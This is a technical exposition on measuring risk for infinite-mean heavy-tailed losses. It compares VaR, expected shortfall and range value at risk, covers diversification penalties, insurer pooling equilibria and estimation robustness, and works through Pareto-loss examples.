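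P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > t) ≥ P(X₁ > t).

The inequality is strict for every t above the minimum if at least two weights are positive. The single loss is smaller than the mix in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers smaller losses and cares only about their amounts and probabilities should therefore prefer the single loss.

The theorem has a short proof for two losses, which Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, use in a more general form. It relies on one property of these losses. When the tail index is 1 or less, x × P(X > x) never falls as x rises. Cutting a position to a fraction θ of its size therefore cuts the chance that it loses more than t by less than the same proportion:

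P(θX > t) = P(X > t/θ) ≥ θ × P(X > t).

Let q = P(X > t). The mix θX₁ + (1 − θ)X₂ exceeds t in each of three mutually exclusive cases.

- Both losses exceed t. This has probability q².
- X₁ is at most t, but (1 − θ)X₂ alone exceeds t. This has probability at least (1 − q) × (1 − θ)q.
- X₂ is at most t, but θX₁ alone exceeds t. This has probability at least (1 − q) × θq.

The three probabilities sum to at least q² + (1 − q)q = q, the probability that the single loss exceeds t. The result extends to any number of losses by induction.

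In the running example, halving a stake divides the chance of a given large loss by only 1.74. A firm that holds one whole loss has a 1% chance of losing more than $3.16 billion. The chance rises to 1.16% if it holds half of each of two independent losses, and to 1.64% if it holds a tenth of each of ten. Splitting the stake ten ways makes it less likely that all of it suffers an extreme loss at once, but it exposes the firm to ten possible extreme losses, and a tenth of one can be enough to exceed the threshold.

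### Why a finite mean rules this out

Chen, Lin and Wang study the property behind these examples, which they call universal VaR superadditivity. A set of losses has it if

VaR(p) of X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ VaR(p) of X₁ + … + VaR(p) of Xₙ, for every p between 0 and 1.

The sum on the right is the VaR that the total would have if the same losses were perfectly positively dependent, because VaR adds up exactly for comonotonic losses. The property therefore means that the total of the independent losses is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold as the total under perfect dependence.

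Diversifying across independent losses with finite means cannot raise VaR at every level. The mean of a total is the sum of the means, however the losses depend on each other, and for non-negative losses it is also the area under the exceedance curve. If one exceedance curve lies on or above another and both have the same finite area, the curves must coincide. So if the VaR of the actual total is at least that of the perfectly dependent total at every level, and the losses have finite means, the two totals must have the same distribution. Chen, Lin and Wang prove that the losses are then comonotonic. They integrate the VaR inequality over all levels above p to show that ES is superadditive for these losses. Since ES is always subadditive, it must be additive at every level, which is possible only for comonotonic losses.

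When the mean is finite, the curves must cross, so a mix that is more likely to exceed some thresholds is less likely to exceed others. In the example of the three loans, the mix is more likely to produce a small loss and less likely to produce a large one. When the mean is infinite, the areas under both curves are infinite, and one curve can lie above the other everywhere. A diversified portfolio of infinite-mean Pareto losses is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given threshold.

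Mohammed shows that if VaR is superadditive at every level without being exactly additive, at least two of the losses in the portfolio must have infinite means.

### Other measures reach the same verdict

Suppose a measure is law-invariant, monotone and positively homogeneous. For two independent infinite-mean Pareto losses with the same distribution, the dominance theorem gives

ρ(X₁ + X₂) ≥ ρ(2X₁) = 2ρ(X₁) = ρ(X₁) + ρ(X₂).

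These results extend beyond VaR. Chen, Lin and Wang prove that if a set of losses, possibly with different distributions, has universal VaR superadditivity, then every law-invariant measure that is monotone and additive for comonotonic losses is also superadditive for them. With a simple normalisation, these measures are the distortion risk measures, a family of weighted averages of quantiles that includes VaR, RVaR and ES. This follows because the measures of the separate losses add up to the measure of their perfectly dependent total, and the actual total is larger than that total in first-order dominance.

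They also consider an agent who divides a fixed total exposure among several losses. If the VaR inequality holds for every choice of weights, and the risk measure scales with position size, the agent minimizes risk by putting everything into the loss with the lowest risk measure.

VaR is usually criticized for penalizing diversification, but that criticism does not hold for these losses. The VaR of the pool is higher than the sum of the VaRs because the pool is more likely to exceed any given amount, and a finite measure that rewarded pooling would rate the riskier position as safer. ES is subadditive here only because both sides of the inequality are infinite, so it gives no guidance on pooling. The criticism still holds for finite-mean losses and for infinite-mean losses to which the theorem does not apply.

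### Dependence

Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove the theorem for losses that are independent or weakly negatively associated. Weak negative association roughly means that learning that one loss is small never makes it more likely that the others are small. The theorem covers every super-Pareto loss, their term for a loss obtained by applying an increasing convex function to a Pareto loss with tail index 1.

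The result is harder to extend to positively dependent losses, which one would expect from catastrophes, since one earthquake or one software flaw can hit many policies. In 2024 the three authors had found no natural model of positive dependence that preserved the result, apart from random mixtures of independence and perfect dependence. Miao, Chen and Li (2026) found such a model in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*. Each loss is a common factor R, such as the severity of a pandemic, multiplied by an individual factor Yᵢ. The individual factors may depend on each other in any way but not on R.

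The argument in this model is simple if the losses have the same distribution. With the individual factors held fixed, a loss RY exceeds t when R exceeds t/Y. Miao and colleagues require the probability of this to be a concave function of Y, which it is if R is Pareto with a tail index of 1 or less. The probability at the average of several individual factors is therefore at least the average of their probabilities, so the mix is at least as likely to exceed t as one of the losses picked at random. Miao and colleagues also prove that if R does not satisfy the condition, some choice of individual factors violates the VaR inequality. They warn that the penalty may disappear under other forms of positive dependence.

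Mohammed's conditions also allow some positive dependence, including a catastrophe shock that hits all lines of business at once. But there is no general theorem that dependent infinite-mean losses always carry a diversification penalty, so a regulator who wants to rely on the penalty has to know something about the dependence.

### Different losses, lumpy losses and the rest of the distribution

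Real portfolios contain losses with different tails. Chen, Embrechts and Wang examined the six lines of banking business, mentioned earlier, whose operational losses have fitted tail indices below 1. Assuming independence, they found that the VaR of the total exceeded the sum of the VaRs at all levels between 95% and 99%, and that the gap widened as the level rose. They conjectured that this would hold in general. Mohammed proved it for Pareto losses with different tail indices, and Chen, Lin and Wang proved the strict version. They start with independent Pareto losses with tail index 1 and raise each to its own power. This works because the penalty still holds after increasing convex transformations, even if each loss has a different one.

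When the losses differ, no single one is the obvious benchmark for the mix, so Vincent compares the mix with a portfolio that puts the whole exposure on one loss, picked at random with probabilities equal to the weights. His "one-basket theorem" gives conditions under which the mix is at least as likely as this portfolio to exceed any given threshold. Under those conditions, the chance that the mix exceeds t is at least the weighted average of the chances for the separate losses, a lower bound that is easy to compute.

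Vincent's conditions can hold for some weights and fail for others, which matters for discrete losses. Chen, Lin and Wang give the example of two independent St. Petersburg lotteries, treated as losses. VaR is superadditive at every level for their sum. But a mix of 10% of one and 90% of the other has a 55% VaR of at most 3.8, compared with 4 for a single lottery, so diversification slightly reduces VaR at that level.

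An infinite mean therefore does not guarantee a penalty at every level. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, show that the tail alone does not guarantee one either. For a broad class of heavy-tailed losses that carry the penalty, they construct another loss with practically the same exceedance curve at large amounts, but for which some mix avoids the penalty at some threshold. If the tail index α is below 1, the ratio n^(1/α − 1) still applies at levels near 1, so the exception occurs at less extreme amounts. Similarly, when losses follow a Pareto curve only above some amount, the theorem of Chen, Embrechts and Wang holds above that amount only under an extra condition on the smaller losses.

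Liu and Mao also study losses that accumulate over time. In one process, where claims of random size arrive at random times, diversification carries no uniform penalty over a short period but does over every sufficiently long one. They find that spreading a fixed exposure over independent copies of a process can raise the probability of ruin within a given time, under conditions on the jump sizes. The probability of ruin matters more directly to insurers than a one-year VaR, because an insurer fails when its accumulated loss first exceeds its capital.

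### Losses with a ceiling

The theorem cannot hold at every threshold if losses have an upper limit, because the mean is then finite. But Chen, Embrechts and Wang show that if each loss in an equally weighted mix of n is capped at B, the VaR of the mix still exceeds the VaR of a single loss at every level where the single VaR is below B/n.

For the running example with a ceiling of $1 trillion, the penalty at 99% is therefore certain for equal pools of up to 316 losses. With a ceiling of $100 trillion, that number rises to more than 31,000. Pooling does help eventually, because the average of very many independent losses with a $1 trillion ceiling approaches their mean of $460 million, far below the VaR of one loss. But few insurers could find several hundred independent risks of this size.

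At these levels, pooling the capped losses raises VaR but lowers ES. ES falls whenever independent losses with a ceiling are pooled, because the pool is less likely to lose an amount near the ceiling. VaR rises because the pool is more likely to lose more than a few billion dollars. An insurer with $3 billion of capital fails in either case, so the benefit that ES measures goes mostly to the creditors and policyholders who bear the loss beyond the capital. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them depends on whose loss the regulator wants to limit.

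Chen, Embrechts and Wang also looked for the penalty in recorded losses, which always have a maximum. They combined 1,274 French marine insurance claims, rescaled to a similar size, with the costs of fighting 10,915 wildfires in Alberta. Treating the two as independent, they found that the VaR of the sum exceeded the sum of the VaRs at all levels below 98.47%. The strength of this comparison is that it uses no fitted model. But 98.47% is below the 99% level that many regulators use, and the results at the highest levels depend on only a few observations. Their test did not reject the hypothesis that the penalty holds at every level for the true distributions, which is weak evidence that it does.

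### What insurers gain by pooling

Suppose ten insurers each hold $3.16 billion of capital against one independent loss like the running example. Each has a 1% chance of failing. If they share all ten losses equally, each insurer's chance of failing rises to 1.64%, and if one fails, they all do. The chance that at least one insurer fails drops from 9.6% to 1.64%, but the expected number of failures rises from 0.10 to 0.16.

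Chen, Embrechts and Wang ask whether insurers would make such an agreement in a market. In their model, each agent starts with a position in one super-Pareto loss and can trade shares of any loss at a market price, which the agent taking on the loss receives as a premium. Each agent minimises its own risk measure plus any cost of changing its total exposure. The measures may differ between agents, but each must be finite for these losses and strictly lower for a loss that is certain to be smaller. An equilibrium is a set of prices and positions at which no agent wants to trade further and the agents together hold all of every loss.

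In every equilibrium, all losses have the same price and each agent ends up with a position in exactly one loss. Agents may swap whole positions, but they do not share losses. If all agents use 99% VaR and trading costs nothing, the price of one unit of the running example is its VaR, $3.16 billion. At that price, an agent is equally well off selling its loss or keeping it, so trading brings no gain.

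By contrast, if the losses are independent with the same finite-mean distribution, and all agents use ES at the same level, the model has an equilibrium in which the agents pool their losses, as in mutual insurance. Each agent's share is the same for every loss and proportional to its initial exposure.

Insurers can still transfer infinite-mean losses to investors from outside the pool. Chen, Embrechts and Wang add outside investors who start without any losses and whose risk measure assigns the insurers' losses a lower value than the insurers' own measure does. If the difference is large enough to cover the initial cost of trading, an equilibrium exists in which both sides gain. Suppose there are three investors per insurer, and that insurers use 99.5% VaR, which is $7.52 billion in the running example, while investors use 99% VaR. Suppose also that costs grow with the square of the change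 in exposure, at the same rate for everyone, and are high enough that insurers keep part of their losses. The paper's formula then gives a price of about $4.25 billion per unit. With more investors, the price falls and insurers transfer more.

The gain comes from differences in risk tolerance and from splitting a large position, not from diversification. Each outside investor takes a share of only one loss. A reinsurer that collects such losses from many insurers would therefore need an advantage other than diversification, such as more capital or a greater tolerance for risk.

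In the model, agents trade shares of uncapped losses, but reinsurance contracts usually limit what the reinsurer pays. If the limit applies to a portfolio's total loss, the dominance theorem still holds, and a mixed portfolio is at least as likely as an undiversified one to produce a payment above any given amount. If each loss has its own limit, the payments have finite means, and a risk-averse reinsurer prefers to spread its exposure over many contracts. Low limits per event can therefore make pooling worthwhile again, but the insurer or its customers then bear the part of each loss above the limit.

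## Range value at risk and other ways of weighting quantiles

VaR and ES are both averages of quantiles. VaR puts all the weight on one level p, while ES spreads it evenly over every level from p to 1. Many other weightings lie between these two. For losses with an infinite mean, a weighting gives a finite number only if it puts little enough weight on levels very close to 1.

### Weighted averages of quantiles

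Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, write all these measures as one formula. With losses as positive numbers it is

ρ(X) = ∫ VaR(u) w(u) du, for u from 0 to 1,

where the weights w(u) are never negative and integrate to 1. The formula also allows a lump of weight on a single level, which VaR needs.

| Measure | Weights |
|---|---|
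| VaR at 99% | All the weight on the level 99% |
| ES at 99% | A weight of 100 on each level above 99% |
| RVaR from 99% to 99.9% | A weight of about 111 on each level in the range, and none elsewhere |
| Any spectral measure | Weights that never fall as the level rises |

The median of the losses beyond the 99% VaR also belongs to the family, since it is the 99.5% VaR. Every member is monotone, cash-additive and positively homogeneous, because each quantile has these properties and averaging preserves them. The weights determine whether the measure is subadditive and for which losses it is finite.

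The same measures have a second form, which is often easier to use. Fuchs, Schlotter and Schmidt (2017), in *On Quantile Risk Measures and Their Domain*, prove the two forms equivalent. For a loss that is never negative,

ρ(X) = ∫ h(P(X > x)) dx, for x from 0 to ∞,

where h(t) is the total weight on levels above 1 − t. The function h, called the distortion function, rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1. With h(t) = t the formula gives the mean, as the sum of the expected costs of all one-dollar layers. Any other choice of h replaces the probability that the loss reaches a layer with a distorted one.

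In the running example, the loss reaches $10 billion with probability 0.4%. The ten-billionth dollar of loss therefore adds 0.4 cents to the mean, 40 cents to the 99% ES and 33 cents to the RVaR from 99% to 99.9%. It adds nothing to the 99% VaR, which is $3.16 billion. The hundred-billionth dollar adds 6 cents to the ES but nothing to the RVaR.

### Range value at risk

For two levels p and q with p below q and q below 1,

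RVaR(p, q) = 1/(q − p) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from p to q.

Cont and colleagues obtained RVaR by changing ES slightly so that its estimates stay stable when the loss distribution changes a little. If the distribution has no jumps, RVaR is the expected loss given that the loss lies between VaR(p) and VaR(q). *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2019) therefore also mentions the name interquantile expectation.

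As q falls towards p, the range shrinks to a single level and RVaR approaches VaR(p), provided the quantile curve has no jump at p. As q rises towards 1, RVaR approaches ES(p), which may be infinite. For any q below 1, RVaR lies between VaR(p) and VaR(q), so it is finite for every loss distribution.

Statisticians have long used the same idea to describe the middle of a distribution. The trimmed mean discards a share 1 − q of the values at each end and averages the rest, so it is RVaR(1 − q, q). The running example has an infinite mean and a median of $24 million, and trimming 1% from each end gives a mean of $88 million. The Winsorized mean keeps the extreme values but replaces each one with the nearest value that trimming would retain. It is $118 million in the example, because the top 1% of outcomes count as $3.16 billion each. RVaR from 99% to 99.9% trims 99% of outcomes from the bottom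 and 0.1% from the top.

When the mean is finite, RVaR also follows from two ES figures:

RVaR(p, q) = [(1 − p) ES(p) − (1 − q) ES(q)] / (q − p).

Fissler and Ziegel point out that when the mean is infinite, the right-hand side is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Software that computes RVaR this way from simulated losses subtracts two estimates that do not converge as the number of simulations grows. It should average the quantiles directly instead.

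### The value for a Pareto loss

The integral of the Pareto quantiles from p to q is the one already worked out for ES, now divided by q − p instead of 1 − p. For a tail index α below 1,

RVaR(p, q) = m × α/(1 − α) × [(1 − q)^(1−1/α) − (1 − p)^(1−1/α)] / (q − p).

In the running example, α/(1 − α) is 4 and the exponent is −0.25. For the range from 99% to 99.9%, the powers of 0.001 and 0.01 are 5.62 and 3.16, and their difference is 2.46. Multiplying by 4 and by $10 million gives $98.4 million, and dividing by 0.009, the width of the range, gives an RVaR of $10.9 billion. The formula also holds for α above 1, where α/(1 − α) and the difference between the powers are both negative. At α = 1, the logarithmic formula given for ES applies, with the same change of divisor.

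The next table starts each range at 99% and gives each loss a minimum of $10 million.

| Upper level | Tail index 2 | Tail index 1 | Tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | $152 million | $2.56 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 99.99% | $182 million | $4.65 billion | $27.6 billion |
| 99.999% | $194 million | $6.91 billion | $58.5 billion |
| 100% (ES) | $200 million | infinite | infinite |

With a tail index of 2, the choice of upper level matters little because RVaR is already close to its limit. With a tail index of 0.8, RVaR grows without bound as the upper level approaches 100%. Raising the upper level from 99.9% to 99.999% multiplies RVaR by more than five, and each further nine eventually multiplies it by 1.78. At this tail index, levels from 99.9% to 99.99% make up one eleventh of the range from 99% to 99.99% but account for 64% of its RVaR.

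RVaR has a clear advantage over ES when it is unclear whether the tail index is above or below 1. For the same $10 million minimum loss, the RVaR from 99% to 99.9% is $1.52 billion at an index of 1.1 and $4.86 billion at 0.9, while the 99% ES goes from $7.2 billion to infinity.

Bairakdar, Cao and Mailhot (2020), in *Range Value-at-Risk*, derive a formula for losses that follow a generalized Pareto distribution only above some threshold. For an exact Pareto loss it reduces to

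RVaR(p, q) = [(1 − q) VaR(q) − (1 − p) VaR(p)] / [(q − p)(1/α − 1)],

and otherwise it contains one more term, which depends on the threshold and the scale of the fitted tail. An analyst who has already estimated the tail and two quantiles can therefore compute RVaR without any simulation. The formula holds for every tail index except exactly 1, where the logarithm takes over.

### Choosing the upper level

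Bairakdar and colleagues recommend RVaR with high values of p and q for infinite-mean losses because no insurer can hold an infinite reserve. They concede that the result may not represent the tail. Firms do need a finite number, but that doesn't favour $10.9 billion over $58.5 billion, so the choice of upper level needs a separate justification.

One possible reason is a limit on what the firm can pay. Suppose the firm in the running example can pay at most $1 trillion. The loss exceeds this amount with probability 0.01%, so the matching upper level is 99.99%, and RVaR is $27.6 billion. But RVaR leaves out the cases in which the firm pays the full $1 trillion. Counting those cases at $1 trillion each raises the average over the worst 1% of outcomes to $37 billion, which is the ES of the capped loss.

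That figure is also a weighted average of quantiles, with 99% of the weight spread evenly from the 99% to the 99.99% quantile and the remaining 1% on the 99.99% quantile. It relates to RVaR as the Winsorized mean relates to the trimmed mean and, like RVaR, is finite even when the mean is infinite. It is the better of the two measures when the upper level represents a limit on payment.

Cont and colleagues observe that if 1 − q is smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of recorded losses, the RVaR computed from the record is practically the same as the computed ES. For a firm with 1,000 losses, trimming at an upper level of 99.99% therefore makes little difference. One could set q at 1 − 1/n for each firm, but then a firm with a longer record would again need more capital for the same risk. A regulator who wants comparable figures has to fix one q for all firms and accept that, for firms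 with short records, the highest quantiles come from a fitted model.

Someone also has to bear the losses above q. Fissler and Ziegel cite a theorem of Embrechts and co-authors that helps to show who. Suppose two parties, one using VaR and the other ES, divide a loss to minimize the sum of their measured risks. The smallest possible sum is an RVaR.

In the running example, let the first party use 99.9% VaR and the second 99.1% ES. The first party takes the whole loss whenever it exceeds $56.2 billion, which happens with probability 0.1%, so its VaR is zero. The second party takes the loss in all other cases, and its worst 0.9% of outcomes average $10.9 billion. RVaR from 99% to 99.9% is therefore the capital of a firm that has transferred the extreme outcomes to a party that holds no capital against them. If that party is the state, the regulator should at least have decided on the level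 at which the state steps in.

The upper level also affects what firms do. Mi, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Dynamic Portfolio Selection under Range Value-at-Risk with Logarithmic Returns*, study an investor who trades continuously and wants to minimize the RVaR of the portfolio's logarithmic return. They find that the best portfolio can leave the investor with nothing in sufficiently bad states, because RVaR excludes the worst outcomes. The probability of these states cannot exceed 1 − q, since losing everything gives a logarithmic return of minus infinity, which would make RVaR infinite if it fell inside the range. A higher q therefore makes ruin less likely in this model, but ruin remains possible for any q below 1.

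Cont and colleagues also suggest averaging VaR at a few chosen levels, which is easier to prescribe and to check. The choice of levels matters even more here. In the running example, the plain average of VaR at 99%, 99.5% and 99.9% is $22.3 billion, twice the RVaR over the same range, because the top level gets a third of the weight.

### Which weightings stay finite

RVaR is finite for every loss because it gives no weight to quantiles above level q. Any other weighted average of quantiles is also finite if it gives no weight to levels close enough to 1 and, when gains can be unlimited, none to levels close enough to 0. For non-negative losses, a weighted average is finite for every loss if and only if it gives no weight to levels close enough to 1.

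To see this, suppose that every level below 1 has some weight above it. Choose levels u₁, u₂, u₃, … that approach 1, and let Wₙ be the total weight above uₙ. Take a loss whose quantiles above uₙ are all at least n/Wₙ, for every n. The levels above uₙ alone contribute at least n to its risk measure. Since this holds for every n, the measure is infinite.

A weighted integral of quantiles up to level 1 can still be finite for many infinite-mean losses, but the weights have to fall towards zero. The weights in a spectral measure cannot do this because they never decrease as the level rises. If some level has a positive weight c, every higher level has a weight of at least c. Those levels then contribute at least c times the integral of the quantile curve from there to 1, which is infinite whenever the mean is. *The Natural Banach Space for Version Independent Risk Measures* (2013) constructs,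 for each spectral measure, the largest space of losses on which it remains finite.

Acerbi introduced spectral measures in 2002 and, according to Fuchs and colleagues, argued that in practice the integral would always exist and be finite. Any value computed from a finite record is finite, but when the mean is infinite, that value depends on the length of the record.

Some spectral measures can be infinite even when the loss has a finite mean. Tasche describes a variant of ES that replaces the loss X with a worse loss Y, chosen so that the smaller of two independent draws of Y has the same distribution as X. If X is a Pareto loss with tail index 2, Y has tail index 1, so the variant is infinite even though the ordinary 99% ES of X is $200 million.

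Tasche's construction takes the square root of each exceedance probability. A power distortion generalises it by replacing the exceedance probability t with t^γ. A γ below 1 raises the probabilities of rare large losses, and a γ above 1 lowers them. The second form of the risk measure then gives the condition for finiteness directly. For a Pareto loss, the distorted exceedance curve is

(m/x)^(αγ), for x ≥ m,

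which is the curve of a Pareto loss with tail index αγ. The area under it is finite only if αγ exceeds 1, and the measure then equals m × αγ/(αγ − 1). At a tail index of 0.8, γ must be above 1.25.

With γ = 2, the measure is the expected value of the smaller of two independent draws of the loss, which is $26.7 million in the running example. This describes typical losses and is far too low for capital. Applying the power distortion to only the worst 1% of outcomes instead gives the 99% VaR multiplied by αγ/(αγ − 1). This version uses every quantile from the 99% level up to 100%.

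The price is that γ takes over the role of the upper level, and the result is more sensitive to the tail index.

| Measure of the worst 1% | Tail index 0.8 | Tail index 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 99% | $3.16 billion | $7.20 billion |
| RVaR from 99% to 99.9% | $10.9 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Power distortion, γ = 2 | $8.4 billion | $25.2 billion |
| Power distortion, γ = 1.5 | $19.0 billion | $151 billion |
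| Power distortion, γ = 1.3 | $82.2 billion | infinite |

A regulator who chose γ = 1.3 for an estimated tail index of 0.8 would set an infinite requirement if the true index were 0.7, a difference well within the usual uncertainty of tail estimates. A large γ avoids this problem for most fitted tails, but only by giving very little weight to the worst outcomes, much as a cut-off does. For capital rules, RVaR's explicit cut-off seems preferable to a power that has to be safely above an unknown threshold.

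### Why finite members of the family are not subadditive

Cont and colleagues and Fuchs and colleagues both report that only the spectral measures in this family are subadditive. A spectral measure is a weighted average of ES at different levels, and it is subadditive because ES is subadditive at each level.

The other direction follows from an example with two overlapping events, which Tasche uses in a related proof. Let each of two contracts lose $1 if its own event happens. Each event has probability s + d, and both happen together with probability s. At least one of them happens with probability s + 2d. The total of the two contracts reaches its first dollar with probability s + 2d and its second with probability s, so its measure is h(s + 2d) + h(s). The separate measures add up to 2h(s + d). Subadditivity therefore requires

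h(s + 2d) − h(s + d) ≤ h(s + d) − h(s).

This means h must rise more slowly as the probability grows. The slope of h at t is the weight on level 1 − t, so the weights must never fall as the level approaches 1.

Any member of the family that is finite for even one infinite-mean loss must break this rule, so it is not coherent. Tasche mentions coherent, law-invariant measures outside the family, such as one based on the semi-deviation, but they are also at least as large as the mean and therefore infinite for these losses.

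The failure can matter for ordinary losses. If a contract costs $1 billion with probability 1%, its RVaR from 99% to 99.9% is $1 billion. A firm could divide the 1% event into ten separate events with probability 0.1% each, and have a different subsidiary insure each one. Each subsidiary would then have an RVaR of zero. Under ES, each would need $100 million, so the total would stay at $1 billion.

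RVaR nevertheless avoids some of the failures of VaR. For the three independent loans discussed earlier, each with a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion, the RVaR from 99% to 99.9% is $444 million per loan, or $1.33 billion in total, against $1 billion for the three together. Diversification lowers the requirement, as it should. But if the chance of default is only 0.1%, each loan has an RVaR of zero and the three together have one of $222 million. The problem now arises for events rarer than about 0.1% instead of 1%, and a higher upper level would limit it to even rarer events.

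For independent infinite-mean Pareto losses, RVaR rightly penalises pooling, just as VaR does. A regulator who adopts RVaR gives up coherence for all losses to get a finite value for those with an infinite mean. The regulator also has to watch for firms that split a risk into pieces, each with too small a probability of loss to affect RVaR.

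## Robustness to data and to model error

The exact distribution of a real loss is unknown, so a firm has to estimate it from recorded or simulated losses before it can compute any risk measure. Cont and colleagues argue that the estimation method and the risk measure should be judged together. They define a risk measurement procedure as a method of estimating the distribution, followed by a measure applied to the estimate. The historical procedure treats the n recorded losses as n equally likely outcomes. Parametric procedures fit a distribution from a chosen family, such as the normal, and apply the measure to it.

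### Which historical estimates are robust

A procedure is robust, in the sense that the statistician Frank Hampel introduced in 1971, if a small change in the distribution that generates the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, for all large enough samples. Cont and colleagues measure the change in the data by the Lévy distance. Two distributions F and G are within a distance ε of each other if

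F(x − ε) − ε ≤ G(x) ≤ F(x + ε) + ε, for every x.

The definition allows a small error in every observation, such as rounding, and an error of any size in a small fraction of observations. Distributions with very different tails can also be close under it. The running example is within 1/400,000 of the same loss capped at $100 trillion, yet the 99% ES is infinite without the cap and $113 billion with it.

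If a historical estimate converges to the true value of a risk measure, it is robust exactly when the measure is continuous in the Lévy distance. With enough data, the estimate approaches the measure's value for the distribution that generated the data, so two nearby distributions with very different values produce very different estimates.

By the main theorem of Cont and colleagues, the historical estimate of a weighted average of quantiles is robust if the weights are zero near levels 0 and 1 and the quantile curve has no jump at any level where the weights have a point mass. If the weights extend to 0 or 1, the estimate is not robust at any distribution. The estimate of RVaR is therefore robust at every distribution, but ES and all other spectral measures never have robust estimates because their weights do not fall as the level approaches 1.

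VaR is robust except where the quantile curve jumps at the chosen level. For example, the 99% VaR of a $1 billion loan is zero if the chance of default is 0.99%, and $1 billion if it is 1.01%. Wang (2018), in *Robustness issues on regulatory risk measures*, remarks that one would have to be very unlucky for the level to fall exactly at such a jump.

Quantile levels near 0 matter only when gains can be unlimited, so for losses that are never negative, the condition on the weights for robustness is the same one that makes a measure finite for every loss. A regulator who chooses weights that keep the measure finite for infinite-mean losses therefore also gets a robust historical estimate. Both properties require giving up subadditivity.

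Cont and colleagues see a conflict between subadditivity and robustness, and they choose robustness. An unstable estimate, they write, "is of little use in practice", even if the measure behind it is coherent. They also cite reasons for thinking that giving up subadditivity matters less than it seems. One study found that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and diversification fails anyway for very heavy tails. Another option is to use measures that don't depend only on the loss distribution, as some exchanges do when they set margins. This does not make coherent measures suitable for infinite-mean losses, since any coherent measure on an atomless space is infinite for some loss with the distribution of the running example.

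### One more observation

Cont and colleagues illustrate the problem with 1,000 loss scenarios supplied by the bank Société Générale for a derivatives portfolio. The historical 99% VaR is $8.887 million and the historical 99% ES is $9.291 million. They then add one more scenario and plot how much each figure changes as the added loss grows.

We can work out the size of the effect from the two figures. The ES is the average of the ten worst losses, so they add up to $92.91 million. A new loss of $20 million pushes the tenth-worst loss out of the average and raises the ES to about $10.4 million, an increase of 12%. The VaR is the eleventh-worst loss, so it rises to the previous tenth-worst loss. That loss can't exceed the average of the ten, $9.291 million, so the VaR rises by no more than 4.5%. If the new loss were $20 billion, the VaR would be the same as with $20 million, but the ES would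 be about $2 billion.

The sensitivity function describes this response for large samples. It is the change in the risk measure, per unit of ε, when a small share ε of losses of size z is mixed into the distribution. Dividing it by n gives the approximate effect of adding one loss of size z to a record of n losses.

For VaR, suppose z is above VaR(p). After the mixing, the chance that the loss is at most x is (1 − ε)F(x) for any x below z. This equals p where F(x) = p/(1 − ε), which is close to p + pε. The new VaR is thus the old quantile at a slightly higher level, and it exceeds the old VaR by pε times the slope of the quantile curve. The slope at p is 1/f(VaR(p)), where f is the probability density. A similar step for small z gives

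- S(z) = p/f(VaR(p)) if z is above VaR(p),
- S(z) = −(1 − p)/f(VaR(p)) if z is below it.

Neither value depends on how far z is from VaR(p), so the function is bounded.

ES equals VaR(p) plus the area under the exceedance curve beyond VaR(p), divided by 1 − p. The mixing shrinks the old area by the factor 1 − ε and adds ε(z − VaR(p)) to it. The shift in VaR(p) itself has no first-order effect, because raising the starting point by a small amount d adds d to the first term and removes (1 − p)d from the area. For z above VaR(p), this gives

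S(z) = (z − VaR(p))/(1 − p) − (ES(p) − VaR(p)).

At the 99% level, each extra dollar in z adds $100 to S(z), which raises the ES of a record of 1,000 losses by 10 cents. One new loss of $100 billion therefore adds roughly $10 billion. When the mean is infinite, the second bracket is infinite and S(z) is undefined, but a new loss has the same effect on a finite record because it replaces the tenth-worst loss in the average of the ten worst.

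The sensitivity of RVaR is the average of the VaR sensitivities over its range. It is also bounded, though the bound can be large. Bairakdar and colleagues use the same sensitivity function to establish that RVaR is robust. The next table gives the approximate change when one loss is added to a record of 1,000 from the running example.

| Estimate | New loss of $100 billion | New loss of $1 trillion | New loss of $10 trillion |
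|---|---|---|---|
| Historical VaR at 99% | $0.39 billion | $0.39 billion | $0.39 billion |
| Historical RVaR from 99% to 99.9% | $5.9 billion | $5.9 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Historical ES at 99% | $9.7 billion | $99.7 billion | $1 trillion |

RVaR reacts fifteen times as strongly as VaR because it uses quantiles near 99.9%, where the quantile curve is steep. With an upper level of 99.99%, which hardly trims a record this short, RVaR would be nearly as exposed to a single loss as ES. The robustness theorem applies only as the record grows, and at that level it offers no protection until the record has about 10,000 losses.

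Wang summarises the classical robustness ranking, from best to worst, as RVaR, VaR, ES. RVaR ranks first because it remains stable when the quantile curve has jumps. VaR moves ahead of RVaR if we instead compare how many corrupted entries each estimate can tolerate. In a record of 1,000 losses, RVaR up to 99.9% discards only the largest, so two arbitrarily large entries can raise it without limit, while the 99% VaR can tolerate about ten.

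### Estimates from fitted models

VaR's robustness depends on estimating it by the historical procedure. If a firm instead fits a normal distribution with mean zero by maximum likelihood, its VaR and ES are both fixed multiples of the root mean square of the recorded losses. Cont and colleagues call the measure that a procedure actually computes its effective risk measure, which here is a multiple of the standard deviation whether the firm set out to measure VaR or ES. This measure's sensitivity to an outlier grows with the square of the outlier's size. With a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, the sensitivity grows in proportion to the outlier's size, so neither estimate is robust.

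In the running example, where losses have an infinite mean, the root mean square of n losses typically grows like n^0.75. A VaR computed from a normal fit therefore goes to infinity as data accumulate, although the true VaR is $3.16 billion.

Fitting a Pareto curve works much better. If the minimum m is known, the maximum likelihood estimate of 1/α is the average of ln(x/m) over the recorded losses. An extreme loss then enters through its logarithm, and the sensitivity of the fitted VaR is

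S(z) = VaR(p) × ln(1/(1 − p)) × (ln(z/m) − 1/α).

The procedure's influence function is unbounded, so the procedure is not robust in Hampel's sense. But adding a $100 billion loss to 1,000 losses from the running example raises the fitted 99% VaR by only about $116 million, and adding a $10 trillion loss raises it by $183 million. Both increases are smaller than the increase in the historical VaR, so a lack of robustness in Hampel's sense can matter little in practice.

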